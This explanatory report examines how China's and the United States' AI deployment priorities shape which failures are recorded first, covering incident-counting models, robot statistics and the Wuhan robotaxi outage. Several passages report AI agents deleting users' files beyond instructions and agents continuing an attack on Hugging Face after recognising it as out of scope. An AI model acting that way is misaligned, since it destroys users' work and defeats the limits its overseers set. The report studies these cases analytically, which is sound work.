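# How national deployment priorities shape which AI failures appear first

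## Why would deployment decide which AI failures appear first?

Some countries put much of their artificial intelligence (AI) into factories, vehicles and robots, while others use it mainly for office and software work, such as writing code, drafting documents, and handling files and accounts. People learn how a technology goes wrong largely by using it, so this choice ought to affect which failures they see first. A country with many robots, for example, has many chances to see one fail. The hypothesis is that national deployment decides which AI failures become visible early, including both accidents and cases in which a system pursues an aim that nobody wanted. China is commonly thought to lean towards machines and the United States towards office work, though each country does a good deal of both.

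In October 2026 an auto-parts maker in Hangzhou had nearly 20 humanoid robots loading and unloading parts along a production line, according to Ecns.cn's *Humanoid robots join the workforce at auto parts factory in Hangzhou* (2026). Such jobs are narrow. Xinhua's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026) describes robots that tap holes in aluminium seat-belt parts or try to separate pieces of slippery fabric. Reflections and dust can interfere with their vision. A robot that misjudges its grip drops a part, jams the line or hits somebody.

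A law professor asked Claude, an AI system made by Anthropic, to renumber some pages, and it deleted his syllabus and a year of lecture notes, Tom's Hardware reported in *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*. Cross (2026), in *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes*, identifies him as William Baude of the University of Chicago and dates the incident to 4 November 2026. Baude recovered the files only because the storage service Dropbox kept earlier versions that Claude could not access. Companies are giving such systems larger tasks than renumbering pages. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), which drew on interviews at 58 firms that use Claude, found that the most valuable uses often involved reorganising roles and workplaces around it.

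The Hangzhou robots are examples of embodied AI, which senses and acts in the physical world through a robot, vehicle or drone. *Embodied AI* (Perlo, Robey and colleagues, 2025) places it at the intersection of two older kinds of system, industrial robots and software agents. An industrial robot is a programmable machine, such as a factory arm, that is usually fixed in place and often has no learned model. A software agent, such as the one Baude used, is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks through computer tools and accounts and has no body. Embodied AI has the robot's body and some of the agent's ability to choose its next step. Many newer machines run on a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and instructions into robot movements by predicting the next item in a sequence, much as a chatbot predicts the next piece of text.

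AI can also have physical effects without a robot, through industrial control systems, which are the computers that read sensors and set valves, motors and switches in a plant or grid. And a country can have many factory robot arms but very little embodied AI, so the number of robots is a poor guide to how much physical equipment AI controls.

### Accident and misalignment

A failure mode is a recurring way in which a system goes wrong, such as a robot's grippers slipping on soft cloth. A single shirt ruined this way is an event rather than a failure mode. Cause is a better basis for sorting failure modes than damage, because very different failure modes can do the same damage.

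An accident is unintended harm from a fault, a misperception or a bad interaction, whatever the system was trying to do. Misalignment is a system competently pursuing something its developers or users did not want. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) makes nearly the same distinction, based on what the system knew. In its example, an AI agent running a power grid overloads a transmission line and burns it out. This is a mistake if the agent did not know the line needed maintenance, but misalignment if it knew what would happen and that its developer did not want it. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) separates the two in the same way.

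*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) cites the 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, as a real case of misalignment. METR, which evaluates AI systems, investigated and found that agents had recognised the attack as unintended and continued. One wrote that the exploit was "outside intended scope", added that the task was impossible and that its peers were doing it, and went on. The agent understood the limit it crossed, and nothing in that passage suggests a faulty sensor or a misread instruction.

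Both machines and office agents can have accidents, and both can be misaligned. Cross describes an office case that has all the features of an accident. In September 2026, Anthropic's coding agent deleted roughly 48,000 project files in 103 seconds, although its user had told it to change only a test copy. The agent misread where the test copy ended because of a directory junction, a Windows feature that makes one folder lead into another. A robot, in turn, could be misaligned if it understood an order to stop but carried on to finish its job.

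Harm does not show whether a system is misaligned, either. Großmann argues that an aligned system can cause harm by accident and that a misaligned one may cause none. Unless someone specifies in advance what the developer or user intended, almost any bad result can be called "unintended" afterwards, and "misalignment" comes to mean failure in general. One can accept this without accepting his larger thesis that alignment is unsolvable.

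Many events are hard to classify even with good definitions. Claude's apology to Baude, quoted by Tom's Hardware, blamed "my own carelessness". This is weak evidence that the deletion was an accident, because a language model's apology is text that suits the occasion. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026), which collected transcripts of AI misbehaviour that users had posted online, faces the same problem, because an agent that deletes files against instructions could be misaligned or just bad at following instructions.

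There is a statistical way to make progress on this, and it shows how much evidence a verdict takes. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, gave models the same question many times over and split the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the part of a model's error that goes in the same direction each time, and variance is the part that changes between runs. The researchers interpreted errors dominated by bias as pursuit of a wrong goal, and errors dominated by variance as closer to industrial accidents. Variance made up a larger share of the error the longer the models reasoned or acted, but these were models from 2025 and the pattern may not hold for current ones. The researchers needed at least 30 samples per question to get stable estimates, and Baude's syllabus is only one sample. An investigator with the same model, files and permissions could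 run the task again, but outsiders rarely have all three, and repeating a robot collision requires rebuilding the scene. Even 30 identical failures wouldn't prove that a robot was pursuing a wrong goal, since a badly calibrated camera would make it miss on the same side every time.

In physical AI systems, the causes of failure overlap. Perlo and colleagues list misspecified goals and misaligned behaviour among the things that could make embodied AI do accidental harm, alongside hardware malfunctions and a poor understanding of how objects behave, as when a robot sets a full glass of milk on a tilted table. *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents* (2026) uses "misalignment" differently, to mean a mismatch between the traits a system showed and the traits workers wanted, such as being imaginative when they wanted it to be practical. It sensibly tests for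 cause by asking whether the incident would have happened without the mismatch. By that definition, 179 of 214 incidents involved misalignment, but this share is little help in estimating how many systems were competently pursuing the wrong goal. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) accepts that reasonable parties may classify the same incident differently. Any count that separates accidents from misalignment therefore needs a category for undetermined cases, which will probably be large.

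Engineers can limit the damage a machine does without first establishing a motive. Functional safety is the practice of setting limits on how often a protective function may fail dangerously. Such a function typically brings the machine to its safe state, the condition its designers chose for when something goes wrong. A factory arm can usually stop, but the safe state is less obvious for an agent halfway through moving a folder.

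### From a failure to a record

The public can learn from an AI failure only if someone records it. An incident record is an entry in a regulator's file, a company's disclosure or a public database of AI harms. Some records concern realised harm, meaning harm that a real party suffered, and others concern harm that someone has only shown to be possible. *Defining AI incidents and related terms*, from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, calls actual harms "AI incidents" and potential dangers "AI hazards". The OECD's list of harms, which *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) reproduces, includes injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of rights and damage to property. It is debatable whether the list covers the loss of a syllabus that was then restored from Dropbox.

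How a database defines an incident affects its total. The AI Incident Database accepts "near harm" events and relies on contributors, who mostly submit news articles. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reports that it held 1,460 incidents, while the OECD's monitor held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards.

Mengesha and colleagues argue that any raw count of incidents mixes at least three things: how readily people observe and report them, how often harm occurs per use, and exposure. Exposure is how much people use a system, counted in machine-hours, miles or tasks, rather than how many units are sold. Reuters's *China's humanoid robots aren't smart enough to take your job* (2026) describes a training centre in southern China where more than 100 humanoids stood in rows while a dozen trainers guided some of them through simple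 tasks. A novice might get one usable movement out of 300 attempts. Those machines would raise a sales figure but add very few hours of factory work.

It helps to split reporting into two steps, because the steps can fail separately. A factory may know perfectly well that a robot broke someone's wrist and tell nobody. An office may never discover that an agent altered a spreadsheet. The central argument then becomes a product of four factors:

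recorded events per day = exposure per day × failures per unit of use × chance that someone notices the failure and traces it to the AI × chance that someone makes it public

The last factor applies only to failures that people have already noticed and traced. Multiplying the factors is right because an event has to get through every step. Mengesha and colleagues describe six such filters between an event and a public database: detection, attribution, recording, disclosure, capture by the database and fit with its scope. They write that biases at these stages "compound multiplicatively". If each filter let through half of what reached it, fewer than 2 events in 100 would reach the database.

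If records arrive independently and at a constant rate, the average wait for the first is one divided by that rate. At half a record a day, the average wait is two days.

### A worked example

This example uses invented numbers for two hypothetical countries. Country A favours machines and runs 1 million machine-hours and 100,000 agent tasks a day. Country B favours office work and runs 100,000 machine-hours and 10 million agent tasks a day. The technology is equally reliable in both, with machines failing once per million hours and agents once per 100,000 tasks. The chance that someone notices and traces a failure is 0.9 for machines and 0.1 for agents. The chance that a traced failure is then published is 0.5 for machines and 0.05 for agents.

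| Country and system | Use per day | Failures per day | Records per day | Average wait for first record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, machines | 1,000,000 hours | 1 | 0.45 | about 2 days |
| A, agents | 100,000 tasks | 1 | 0.005 | 200 days |
| B, machines | 100,000 hours | 0.1 | 0.045 | about 22 days |
| B, agents | 10,000,000 tasks | 100 | 0.5 | 2 days |

On average, machine failures appear first in A and agent failures appear first in B, as the hypothesis predicts, but chance can reverse the order. The probability that a machine failure is recorded before an agent failure is the machine rate divided by the sum of the two rates. This is 99% in A and about 8% in B, so roughly one in twelve countries with exactly B's habits would still see a machine failure first.

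If factories in A keep quiet, the chance that a noticed machine failure becomes public might drop from 0.5 to 0.001, with nothing else changed. Machines still fail once a day and people on the shop floor still notice. But public records of these failures now arrive at a rate of 0.0009 a day, so the average wait for the first one rises to about 1,100 days. The agent record, with an average wait of 200 days, will now probably come first. AI in A will then seem to go wrong in offices, even though its deployment is the same. The order reverses once fewer than about 1 in 180 noticed machine failures become public.

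In A, machines and agents each fail once a day. Even when nobody keeps failures quiet, the machine record comes first only because a machine failure is 90 times as likely to be recorded. In this example, deployment explains only the difference between A and B, which a person looking at A alone could not see.

The constant rate is a simplification, and real fleets won't fail at one. A common-cause failure is one fault that disables many units at the same time, such as a bad update sent to every robot of one model. If A's failures came in batches of 100, with one batch every 100 days or so, the average would still be one failure a day, but the first record would take about 100 days instead of 2. When use is growing fast, by contrast, the first record tends to come sooner than the initial rate implies.

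In practice, recorded incidents can rise while the failure rate falls. Mengesha and colleagues studied conversations in which American users sought support from chatbots about suicide or self-harm. Matching entries in the AI Incident Database rose from 2 in 2024 to 12 in 2025. They estimate that such conversations tripled over the same period, from about 4 million to 12 million, while those in which the chatbot responded badly rose from 2.4 million to 4 million. These estimates are rough because they extrapolate OpenAI's figures to the whole market, but they imply that the share of conversations that went badly fell from about 60% to about a third.

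### What would count against the claim

The order in which failures appear cannot by itself prove that deployment decides which come first. The order in A reversed even though deployment had not changed, and someone who saw only the public records would have drawn the wrong conclusion about both A's factories and its offices. With four factors and good measurements of perhaps one, a defender of the claim can also explain away any contrary result by supposing that reporting was better or worse than it looked. The claim is worth testing only if its defenders say beforehand how large they think the reporting gap is.

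The most direct evidence against the claim that deployment decides which AI failures appear first would be two countries with very different mixes of machines and office agents, similar reporting duties, and the same order of failures. Similar duties are hard to find, and reporting habits differ even under the same law. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) points out that companies that invest more in detection also find more violations. A country that monitors AI more carefully can therefore appear more dangerous than it is.

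Changes within one country are easier to interpret. Mengesha and colleagues note that stable biases cancel out in comparisons over time if the counting method stays fixed. If a country's agent tasks grew tenfold while its reporting rules and press attention stayed the same, records of agent failures should also grow about tenfold, unless agents had become more reliable. Records that barely changed would count against the claim. It would also count against the claim if a new reporting duty reversed the order of failures while deployment stayed the same, because reporting would then have caused the change.

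Private records could provide even stronger evidence against the claim that deployment decides which failures appear first. Repair logs, insurance claims and hospital notes can record failures that were never made public. If they showed that a machine-heavy country had agent failures well before its first robot injury, at rates its exposure could not explain, the claim would be wrong, and secrecy could not account for the discrepancy.

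The part of the claim about misalignment is harder to support. It requires cases whose cause investigators can establish, and evidence on whether the same model misbehaves as often per task when controlling a robot as when working on a computer. If the rates differ widely, they could determine which failures appear first, regardless of how widely each system is deployed. Software also crosses borders more easily than machinery. When an American company discloses that its agent ignored a limit, engineers in Shenzhen can read about it the same afternoon, and it becomes hard to say in which country that failure appeared first.

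## Which countries put AI into machines, and which into office work?

China installed more factory robots in 2025 than all other countries combined, and the largest AI software companies are American. This partly supports the common view that China builds robots and America builds chatbots. But the two governments' written plans fit that view less well, and it exaggerates how much the countries differ in exposure.

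### What China has planned

In August 2025 China's cabinet, the State Council, issued a plan called "AI Plus" to spread AI through six fields: science and technology, industry, consumption, people's livelihoods, governance and global cooperation. Its main target is a "penetration rate" for smart devices and intelligent agents of more than 70% by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030, according to *Opinions of the State Council* (2025), translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

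The devices covered by this target include connected cars, phones and computers with built-in AI, smart homes and wearables as well as robots, according to a longer translation in Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy. The target therefore does not favour robots, and phones alone could get China much of the way to 70%. The plan also promotes agents for office work in software, finance, business services and legal services.

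It is unclear what the 70% is a percentage of. Geopolitechs interprets it as a percentage of people. Sheehan, in *China's Big AI Diffusion Plan is Here. Will it Work?*, argues that the targets in such documents are often too vague to measure and really serve to signal a priority. Officials then compete to act on that priority because their promotions depend on doing so, and companies follow the subsidies. If Sheehan is right, there will probably be no way to tell in 2027 whether China hit its target.

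A later plan for manufacturing is more concrete. CSET's *Implementation Opinions on the “AI + Manufacturing” Special Initiative* lists 1,000 industrial agents, 500 typical uses and 100 industrial datasets, all due by 2027. The translators highlight its emphasis on agents. Agents make it harder to sort countries by whether they put AI into machines or office work, because an agent that reschedules a production line is software, but its mistakes affect physical goods.

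Euclera's *15th Five Year Plan*, an English translation of China's plan for 2026 to 2030, lists embodied AI as one of six "industries of the future", alongside quantum technology, biomanufacturing, hydrogen and fusion power, brain-computer interfaces and 6G. A box on new industries puts it second of ten, after computer chips, and calls for coordinated training sites and faster commercialisation of humanoid robots. The International Federation of Robotics, the robot industry's trade body, says the plan places robotics "at the heart of its modern industrial system" and focuses AI research on physical applications. That seems too strong, since the plan gives hydrogen much the same standing. The plan also promotes AI in finance, logistics and software services, according to AI News' *China's five-year plan details the targets for AI deployment*.

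### Funds, subsidies and deadlines

Spending is stronger evidence that China leans towards putting AI into machines. Chang, Arcesati and Junusova (2026) of MERICS, a German institute that studies China, describe this spending in *Embodied AI: China's Ambitious Path to Transform its Robotics Industry*. A national venture capital fund and three regional funds have 1 trillion yuan (about €120 billion) to invest over 20 years in robotics and other new technologies. Some provinces and cities pay up to 30% of the cost of innovative automation projects, or offer discounts on humanoid robots.

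In China, much of the support for embodied AI comes from local governments, which have tended to back what their own companies already do well. Zvenyhorodskyi and Singer (2025) of the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, report in *Embodied AI: China's Big Bet on Smart Robots* that Beijing's city government favoured chips, Shanghai's favoured components such as sensors, Guangdong and Zhejiang backed complete humanoids, and Hubei backed smart vehicles. They warned that without detailed central guidance the provinces could end up duplicating each other's efforts. There are already signs of this. In November 2026 Beijing's officials published a plan to have five world-class makers of complete humanoids by 2028, according to People's Daily Online's *北京市、エンボディドAIロボット産業のイノベーション拠点構築を目指す* (2026), which puts the city in direct competition with Guangdong and Zhejiang.

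A city can also invest in a company. *The AI Race Goes Global*, from the Harvard Business School AI Institute, summarises research by Hao Chen and Meg Rithmire on UBTECH, a humanoid robot maker based in Shenzhen. The government of Liuzhou, a car-making city, invested 200 million yuan to bring UBTECH into local supply chains. The company's plant there reportedly built its first Walker S2 robot in June 2025 and its thousandth that December.

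In June 2026 two of China's central agencies told local governments and state-owned companies to get humanoids and other embodied AI into regular work by the end of the year. *From dance to factory floor* (Tian, 2026) reports a goal of 10,000 deployed units and more than 100 valuable uses, with progress reports due by the end of November. Ten provinces and cities took part, along with the central state companies. One aim was to collect data. According to *Two government agencies move to accelerate humanoid robot development* (Gasgoo, 2026), the industry has less than a hundredth of the real-world robot data it needs, because robots must gather it by trial and error instead of downloading it from the internet. Gasgoo adds that many robots that move fluidly in a laboratory do much worse on real production lines, where the light changes and the floors are uneven. The programme therefore deploys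 robots partly so that they can learn from their failures at real work.

### American policy and American money

The White House's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, mostly concerns models and the data centres that run them. A short section on robots, drones and self-driving cars recommends research funding and talks with industry about supply chains, but sets no deployment target. According to the International Federation of Robotics, the automation trade association A3 was still asking lawmakers in 2026 for a national robotics strategy. A3 wants a federal robotics office, tax incentives and a requirement that the government buy American robots.

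Private spending is much larger. *China is running multiple AI races*, from the Washington think tank Brookings, puts the AI spending that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft have announced for 2026 at $650 billion. Data centres can support robots as well as office work, because the same chips can train models for both. But the companies paying for them mostly sell software, advertising and cloud computing, and a cloud company can easily sell an agent that works in a customer's files and accounts. CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* notes that Google, Microsoft and Amazon hold more than half of the world's cloud infrastructure market, and that China's low rate of cloud use makes it harder to roll out and upgrade AI there.

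American interest in embodied AI is also mostly private, as Zvenyhorodskyi and Singer observe, but it isn't small. Gasgoo reported in June 2026 that Tesla was preparing a production line designed to make a million humanoid robots a year. Three robots made by the American company Figure AI had sorted about 249,600 packages in a 200-hour livestream. Tesla's million is a design capacity, not a count of working robots, and the livestream was a demonstration, but both projects suggest that the United States has not left embodied AI to other countries.

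### Counting robots

The best international counts cover industrial robots. The installation figures below come from the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*. The numbers of robots in use are calculated from national shares of the world total in Müller (2025), in *World Robotics 2025*, and the last column comes from the federation's *Robot Density Surges in Europe, Asia and Americas*.

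| Country | Installed in 2025 | In use, 2024 | Robots per 10,000 manufacturing workers, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 354,000 | about 2,030,000 | 166 |
| United States | about 38,500 | about 390,000 | 307 |
| Japan | 36,219 | about 450,000 | 446 |
| South Korea | 30,000 | about 390,000 | 1,220 |
| Germany | under 25,000 | about 280,000 | 449 |

China's installations made up 59% of the world total and rose 20% in a year. Japan's fell 19% in the same year, which let the United States move into second place.

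Until recently, the federation ranked China above both Germany and the United States in robot density, the number of robots per 10,000 manufacturing workers. Müller put China's density at 567 for 2024. Michael, in *China's Robot Density is Overstated*, worked backwards from the 2023 figures and found that they implied a manufacturing workforce of only 37 million. That is close to an official count that leaves out private companies and rural ones. A national census had found 105 million manufacturing employees, plus 18 million self-employed people. Using the 105 million figure lowers China's 2023 density from 470 to 167.

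The federation has since revised its figure for 2024 to 166. This is close to Michael's number partly by luck, because the two figures are for different years. A density of 166 in 2024 implies about 122 million workers, which is roughly the total including the self-employed. Without the self-employed, the density would be about 193, still well below the American 307.

If every robot ran for the same number of hours and failed equally often, China's larger total would give it about five times as many robot failures as the United States, and its first failure of any given type would probably come sooner. But an American factory worker would be nearly twice as likely as a Chinese one to work near a robot that failed. Density is therefore a better guide than the total to how dangerous robots seem to the people who work beside them. South Korea, which has by far the highest density, might notice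 a pattern of injuries that a bigger country would miss.

Neither measure counts machine-hours, and neither shows how many of the robots use AI.

### Fixed arms, humanoids and taxis

Chang and colleagues point out that most of China's factory robots are fixed machines built for a single purpose, such as assembly or sorting. When such a machine hits somebody, it has usually followed its program into a space where a person was standing. This kind of accident is important, but engineers have known about it for decades and it reveals little about how AI fails.

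Humanoids are closer to what the plans describe, but there are far fewer of them. Chang and colleagues put China's 2025 output at 12,800, about 90% of the world total. They compare this with 556,000 industrial robots, but one of their charts gives 773,074, so production figures need some caution. Most of the humanoids went to training centres, laboratories, logistics companies and factories. In factories they typically did limited tasks in small trials, and UBTECH's founder rated them "only half as efficient as humans".

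*China expects humanoid robot production to exceed 100,000 units this year* (Zhang, 2026) reports an October 2026 briefing by Wei Wei, an official at China's industry ministry. Wei said that production had exceeded 40,000 by the end of June, but did not make clear whether that covered only the first half of the year or all humanoids made so far. Wei expected more than 100,000 for the whole of 2026, about eight times the output of 2025. But 100,000 humanoids would equal only about 5% of the factory robots that China had in 2024. The June programme aimed to put 10,000 units to regular work by the end of the year, so China is probably making far more humanoids than it is putting to work.

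Humanoids are also only one form of embodied AI, and in self-driving cars the United States looks much less like a country that puts AI mainly into office work. According to Brookings, Waymo and Tesla are widely regarded as the world leaders in autonomous driving. Waymo runs large fleets of driverless taxis in American cities, where they have to interpret streets full of strangers, which a welding arm never does. An hour of robotaxi service therefore tests AI in the physical world much more than an hour of factory welding does. Chinese companies such as Baidu, Pony.ai and WeRide also run robotaxis, and delivery vehicles and drones are becoming common in Shenzhen and Shanghai. Any count of embodied AI that leaves out these vehicles will overstate China's lead.

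### Counting office use

The usual surveys contain no count of office AI comparable to the count of robots. CSIS compares three of them, and they differ on which country is ahead. In a July 2024 survey, 83% of Chinese organisations used generative AI, compared with 65% of American ones, although a slightly larger share of American organisations had fully implemented it. McKinsey found almost no difference in March 2025, with 56% in Greater China and 57% in North America. Microsoft estimated in November 2025 that 26.3% of working-age Americans used AI, compared with 15.4% of working-age Chinese. Because China has a much larger population, this still comes to about 150 million users there and 58 million in the United States.

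All three surveys are more than a year old, a long time for this technology. They also measure only whether people or organisations use AI at all. Somebody who asks a chatbot for a recipe counts the same as somebody who runs twenty agents on a company's accounts, though only the second is much exposed to the failures of software agents. American companies probably lead in that kind of use, given their advantage in cloud computing, but the surveys don't show it.

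China also has software agents outside the office. Brookings describes phones with agents that operate apps as a person would, to order food, book concert tickets or arrange travel. ByteDance has launched one with the phone maker ZTE, Huawei is working with app developers so that their agents can interact, and Alibaba is building agents into its shopping and other consumer services. Some of these agents have had trouble accessing major apps such as WeChat. Booking the wrong flight is a software agent's failure, just as deleting a folder by mistake is. China may even have been ahead of the United States in phone agents in early 2026, when Apple had yet to release comparable features.

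China has about 13 factory robots per 1,000 AI users and the United States has about 7, based on Microsoft's estimates of AI users. By this rough measure, China is about twice as machine-heavy. The gap was much larger in the worked example, where invented numbers gave the machine-heavy country 1,000 times as many machine-hours per agent task as the office-heavy one. The measure is crude because it counts robots rather than machine-hours, most of these robots have no modern AI, and most users are not running agents. If Americans give agents far more work per person, the true difference could be several times larger. But if it is anywhere near twofold, differences in reliability or reporting could easily decide which failures appear first.

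### Four countries between the extremes

Japan's cabinet adopted the country's first AI Basic Plan in December 2025. The plan treats "physical AI" (AI in robots and other machines) as an area where Japanese industry can build on existing strengths. It also calls for much wider use of AI by civil servants and the public. Japan has a much smaller population than the United States but more factory robots in use, and the International Federation of Robotics expects no major recovery in new installations soon. Japan would be a good place to look for failures that come with an older stock of robots.

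South Korea is pursuing AI for both machines and office work. In April 2025 its industry ministry launched the K-Humanoid Alliance, a group of companies, universities and research institutes that aims to make the country a leader in humanoid robots by 2030. A few months later the science ministry chose five teams to build Korean foundation models, the large general models used in chatbots and agents. Korea's very high robot density long predates both schemes. The International Federation of Robotics attributes it to the electronics and car industries, and annual robot installations have stayed around 31,000 since 2019.

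Germany's High-Tech Agenda, which the cabinet adopted in July 2025, aims for AI to generate 10% of economic output by 2030. AI use at either a machine-tool maker or an insurance office could count toward that target, although the agenda also supports AI-based robotics. Germany accounted for 41% of the European Union's robot installations in 2025, with carmakers as the largest users, but its installations fell by 8% that year. Because Germany already has many robots and the total is growing slowly, new types of robot failure there are more likely to come from adding AI to existing factories than from a sudden increase in the number of robots.

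The United Kingdom comes closest to putting AI only into office work. Its AI Opportunities Action Plan of January 2025 makes 50 recommendations, mostly about computing power, data, skills and the use of AI in public services, with robots only a marginal concern. Britain was not among the world's 20 most robot-dense countries in 2024, though eight other Western European countries were, according to the International Federation of Robotics. If deployment determines which failures appear first, Britain should see failures of AI agents well before failures of AI-driven factory robots, and a British record of mostly robot failures would be hard to explain.

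### A different bet, or several at once?

Zvenyhorodskyi and Singer make the clearest case for a divide, arguing that Washington and most of Silicon Valley concentrate on language models and digital applications, while Beijing "has placed a fundamentally different bet" on AI that acts in the physical world. Their evidence is mainly official reports, speeches and local funding. Embodied AI entered the Chinese government's annual work report in March 2025, two months after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model and convinced many people that Chinese AI had matured. Chen and Rithmire go further in research summarised by the Harvard Business School AI Institute, writing that "while Silicon Valley builds chatbots, Shenzhen builds robots". They see American AI mainly as a way to amplify mental work, in keeping with a service economy.

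Brookings describes Chinese companies as competing in three races, for efficiency, adoption and physical integration. Its account partly agrees with Zvenyhorodskyi and Singer's, since Brookings also calls China's approach "a fundamentally different bet" and they acknowledge that language models remain important to Beijing. They disagree about how central robots are. Zvenyhorodskyi and Singer treat robots as Beijing's route to leadership in AI, while Brookings treats them as part of one of the three races. Brookings also counts smart glasses and agent phones as physical integration, although a phone that orders dinner is running a software agent. Some of the apparent Chinese lean towards machines comes from classifying products this way.

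CSIS accepts that the United States and China are heading in different directions but doubts that China is better at spreading AI through its economy. It also notes that American companies increasingly build on Chinese models. Airbnb, for example, uses Alibaba's Qwen model for customer service, so any mistake that system makes occurs in an American deployment of a Chinese model.

The Brookings account is more useful for judging which failures appear first, because it matches what people in China are using. The Carnegie account is a better guide to where Chinese officials are putting effort, and so perhaps to where exposure will grow fastest.

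### How much is policy, and how much is the market?

Figures from the International Federation of Robotics imply that China's entire lead over the United States in robots in use comes from its much larger manufacturing sector. China has about 9.5 times as many manufacturing workers and about half as many robots per worker. The two countries also install robots at a similar rate relative to their workforces. In 2025 China added about 29 robots for every 10,000 manufacturing workers, and the United States, which has no national robotics strategy, added about 30. In Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026), the federation's president, Jane Heffner, credits China's success to a national robotics strategy that began ten years ago, but the size of its manufacturing sector seems to explain most of it.

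Policy may still have mattered. It helped build the manufacturing sector, and China has raised its robot density quickly from a low base, by 17% in 2024 compared with 4% in North America. Jeff Burnstein, A3's president, told The Robot Report that at this pace China is likely to advance quickly relative to other countries. But electronics firms and carmakers are the largest buyers of robots in both China and South Korea, and carmakers also lead in Germany and the United States. A country's mix of industries seems to predict its use of factory robots better than its AI strategy does.

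Humanoids are different because few buyers would want them yet at the market price. An industrial humanoid in China costs 300,000 to 500,000 yuan, according to Chang and colleagues, who cite a brokerage's estimate that it would have to cost about 160,000 to be worth buying. That estimate assumes the robot replaces a worker costing 80,000 yuan a year and pays for itself in two years. A robot that worked at half a person's speed would have to cost even less, unless it worked much longer hours. Government discounts, training centres and state companies with deadlines fill much of this gap, and without them far fewer humanoids would be at work in China.

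Private companies build American AI agents and private customers pay for them, while federal policy mostly helps with infrastructure. The Chinese government promotes agents, but competition among ByteDance, Alibaba and others would probably have produced agent phones anyway. The Harvard Business School AI Institute reports that China's internet regulator had registered 1,177 generative AI services by early 2026, and that nearly a quarter came from organisations linked to the state.

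American policy has shaped China's pattern too. Export controls on advanced chips make it very hard for Chinese companies to match American computing power, and Brookings regards this as one reason they compete on efficiency and applications. Sheehan also cites data showing that private investment in Chinese AI companies fell from about $25 billion in 2021 to $8.6 billion in 2024. That leaves more to local governments, many of which are short of cash. In Sheehan's more optimistic scenario, the richest places, such as Beijing, Shanghai and Shenzhen, can still afford to experiment and will work out the problems for everyone else.

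This difference in who pays could affect when failures appear more than the number of robots does. A private factory can wait until a humanoid is reliable enough to be worth its cost, but a state company that has to report progress by the end of November will tend to put robots to work while they are still bad at the job. If so, China should see humanoid failures earlier than it would if demand alone drove deployment, and the failures should cluster in the places and months specified in the programmes.

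## What goes wrong first with robots and driverless cars?

China and the United States are most alike in their use of embodied AI in driverless taxis. Each country had an incident in which large numbers of these cars stopped in traffic at the same time, and the two incidents happened within fifteen weeks of each other. These stoppages are among the best-documented failures of embodied AI in regular service, and they are very different from the failure people usually imagine, in which a robot hits somebody.

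### The night the taxis stopped in Wuhan

At 8:57 p.m. on 31 March 2026, police in the Chinese city of Wuhan began receiving reports of driverless taxis blocking the roads, according to Caixin Global's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). The internet company Baidu runs the taxis under the name Apollo Go. A traffic officer said at least 100 had stopped, in a video cited in Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). Early the next morning, the police said nobody was injured and blamed a suspected "system failure".

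*Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) includes an account of the evening that one passenger, Lu Guanggu, gave to the news site Jiemian. His car stopped abruptly on an elevated section of the Third Ring Road, and a trip that normally takes 20 minutes took nearly two hours. The app still showed the trip as active, and customer service didn't answer. After about half an hour, a recorded message in the car gave a "network issue" as the cause. The doors opened, but Lu stayed inside because of the traffic.

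Help was very uneven. A 26-year-old livestreamer needed more than a dozen calls to reach customer service, which told him to stay in the car, according to Insurance Journal's *Baidu Robotaxis Freeze Mid-Ride in Wuhan, Trap Passengers* (2026). After an hour he called the police, who found somebody to drive the car to safety. Another passenger reached an agent through the SOS button within seconds and was promised a refund, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026). But in 凤凰网科技's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026), a passenger says the system hung up on repeated SOS calls.

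Accounts differ on the size of the outage. 数智研究社's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026) reports that 80 to 100 cars stopped. The Next Web's *More than 100 Baidu robotaxis froze mid-traffic in Wuhan* (2026) puts Apollo Go's fleet in the city at more than 1,000, and Smy's *China suspends robotaxi permits after mass outage* (2026) puts it at around 1,000, so about a tenth of the fleet stopped. Baidu has not explained what happened to the rest or said how many of them were on the road that evening.

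There were probably some collisions. Wang mentions online videos of stopped cars with rear-end damage, and Smy cites a trade publication's count of at least three road accidents. Neither account contradicts the police, who reported no injuries.

The cause is unconfirmed, though a lost connection fits the evidence best. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang that the cars had more likely lost contact with Baidu's backend computers than had a driving software failure. The analysts in TechNode's *Apollo Go robotaxi glitch in China's Wuhan triggers major traffic delays* (2026) also allow for a flaw in the algorithms. One passenger's screen showed an abnormal driving system, but the agent on the phone called it a network failure. 数智研究社 presents the lost connection as fact but gives no source. Wuhan's transport bureau promised in April to publish its investigation's findings, but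 FintecDaily noted in September that Baidu had still not disclosed the cause.

Apollo Go suspended its Wuhan service the day after the outage, and regulators froze new robotaxi permits nationwide. The cars returned in August, mostly to outlying districts with lighter traffic.

### When stopping is dangerous

Ordinary breakdowns happen one car at a time. If each of 1,000 cars independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of breaking down on a given evening, one will break down on average, and the chance of ten or more doing so is roughly one in ten million. A hundred cars stopping together therefore points to a common-cause failure in something they share, such as a server, mobile network or software update.

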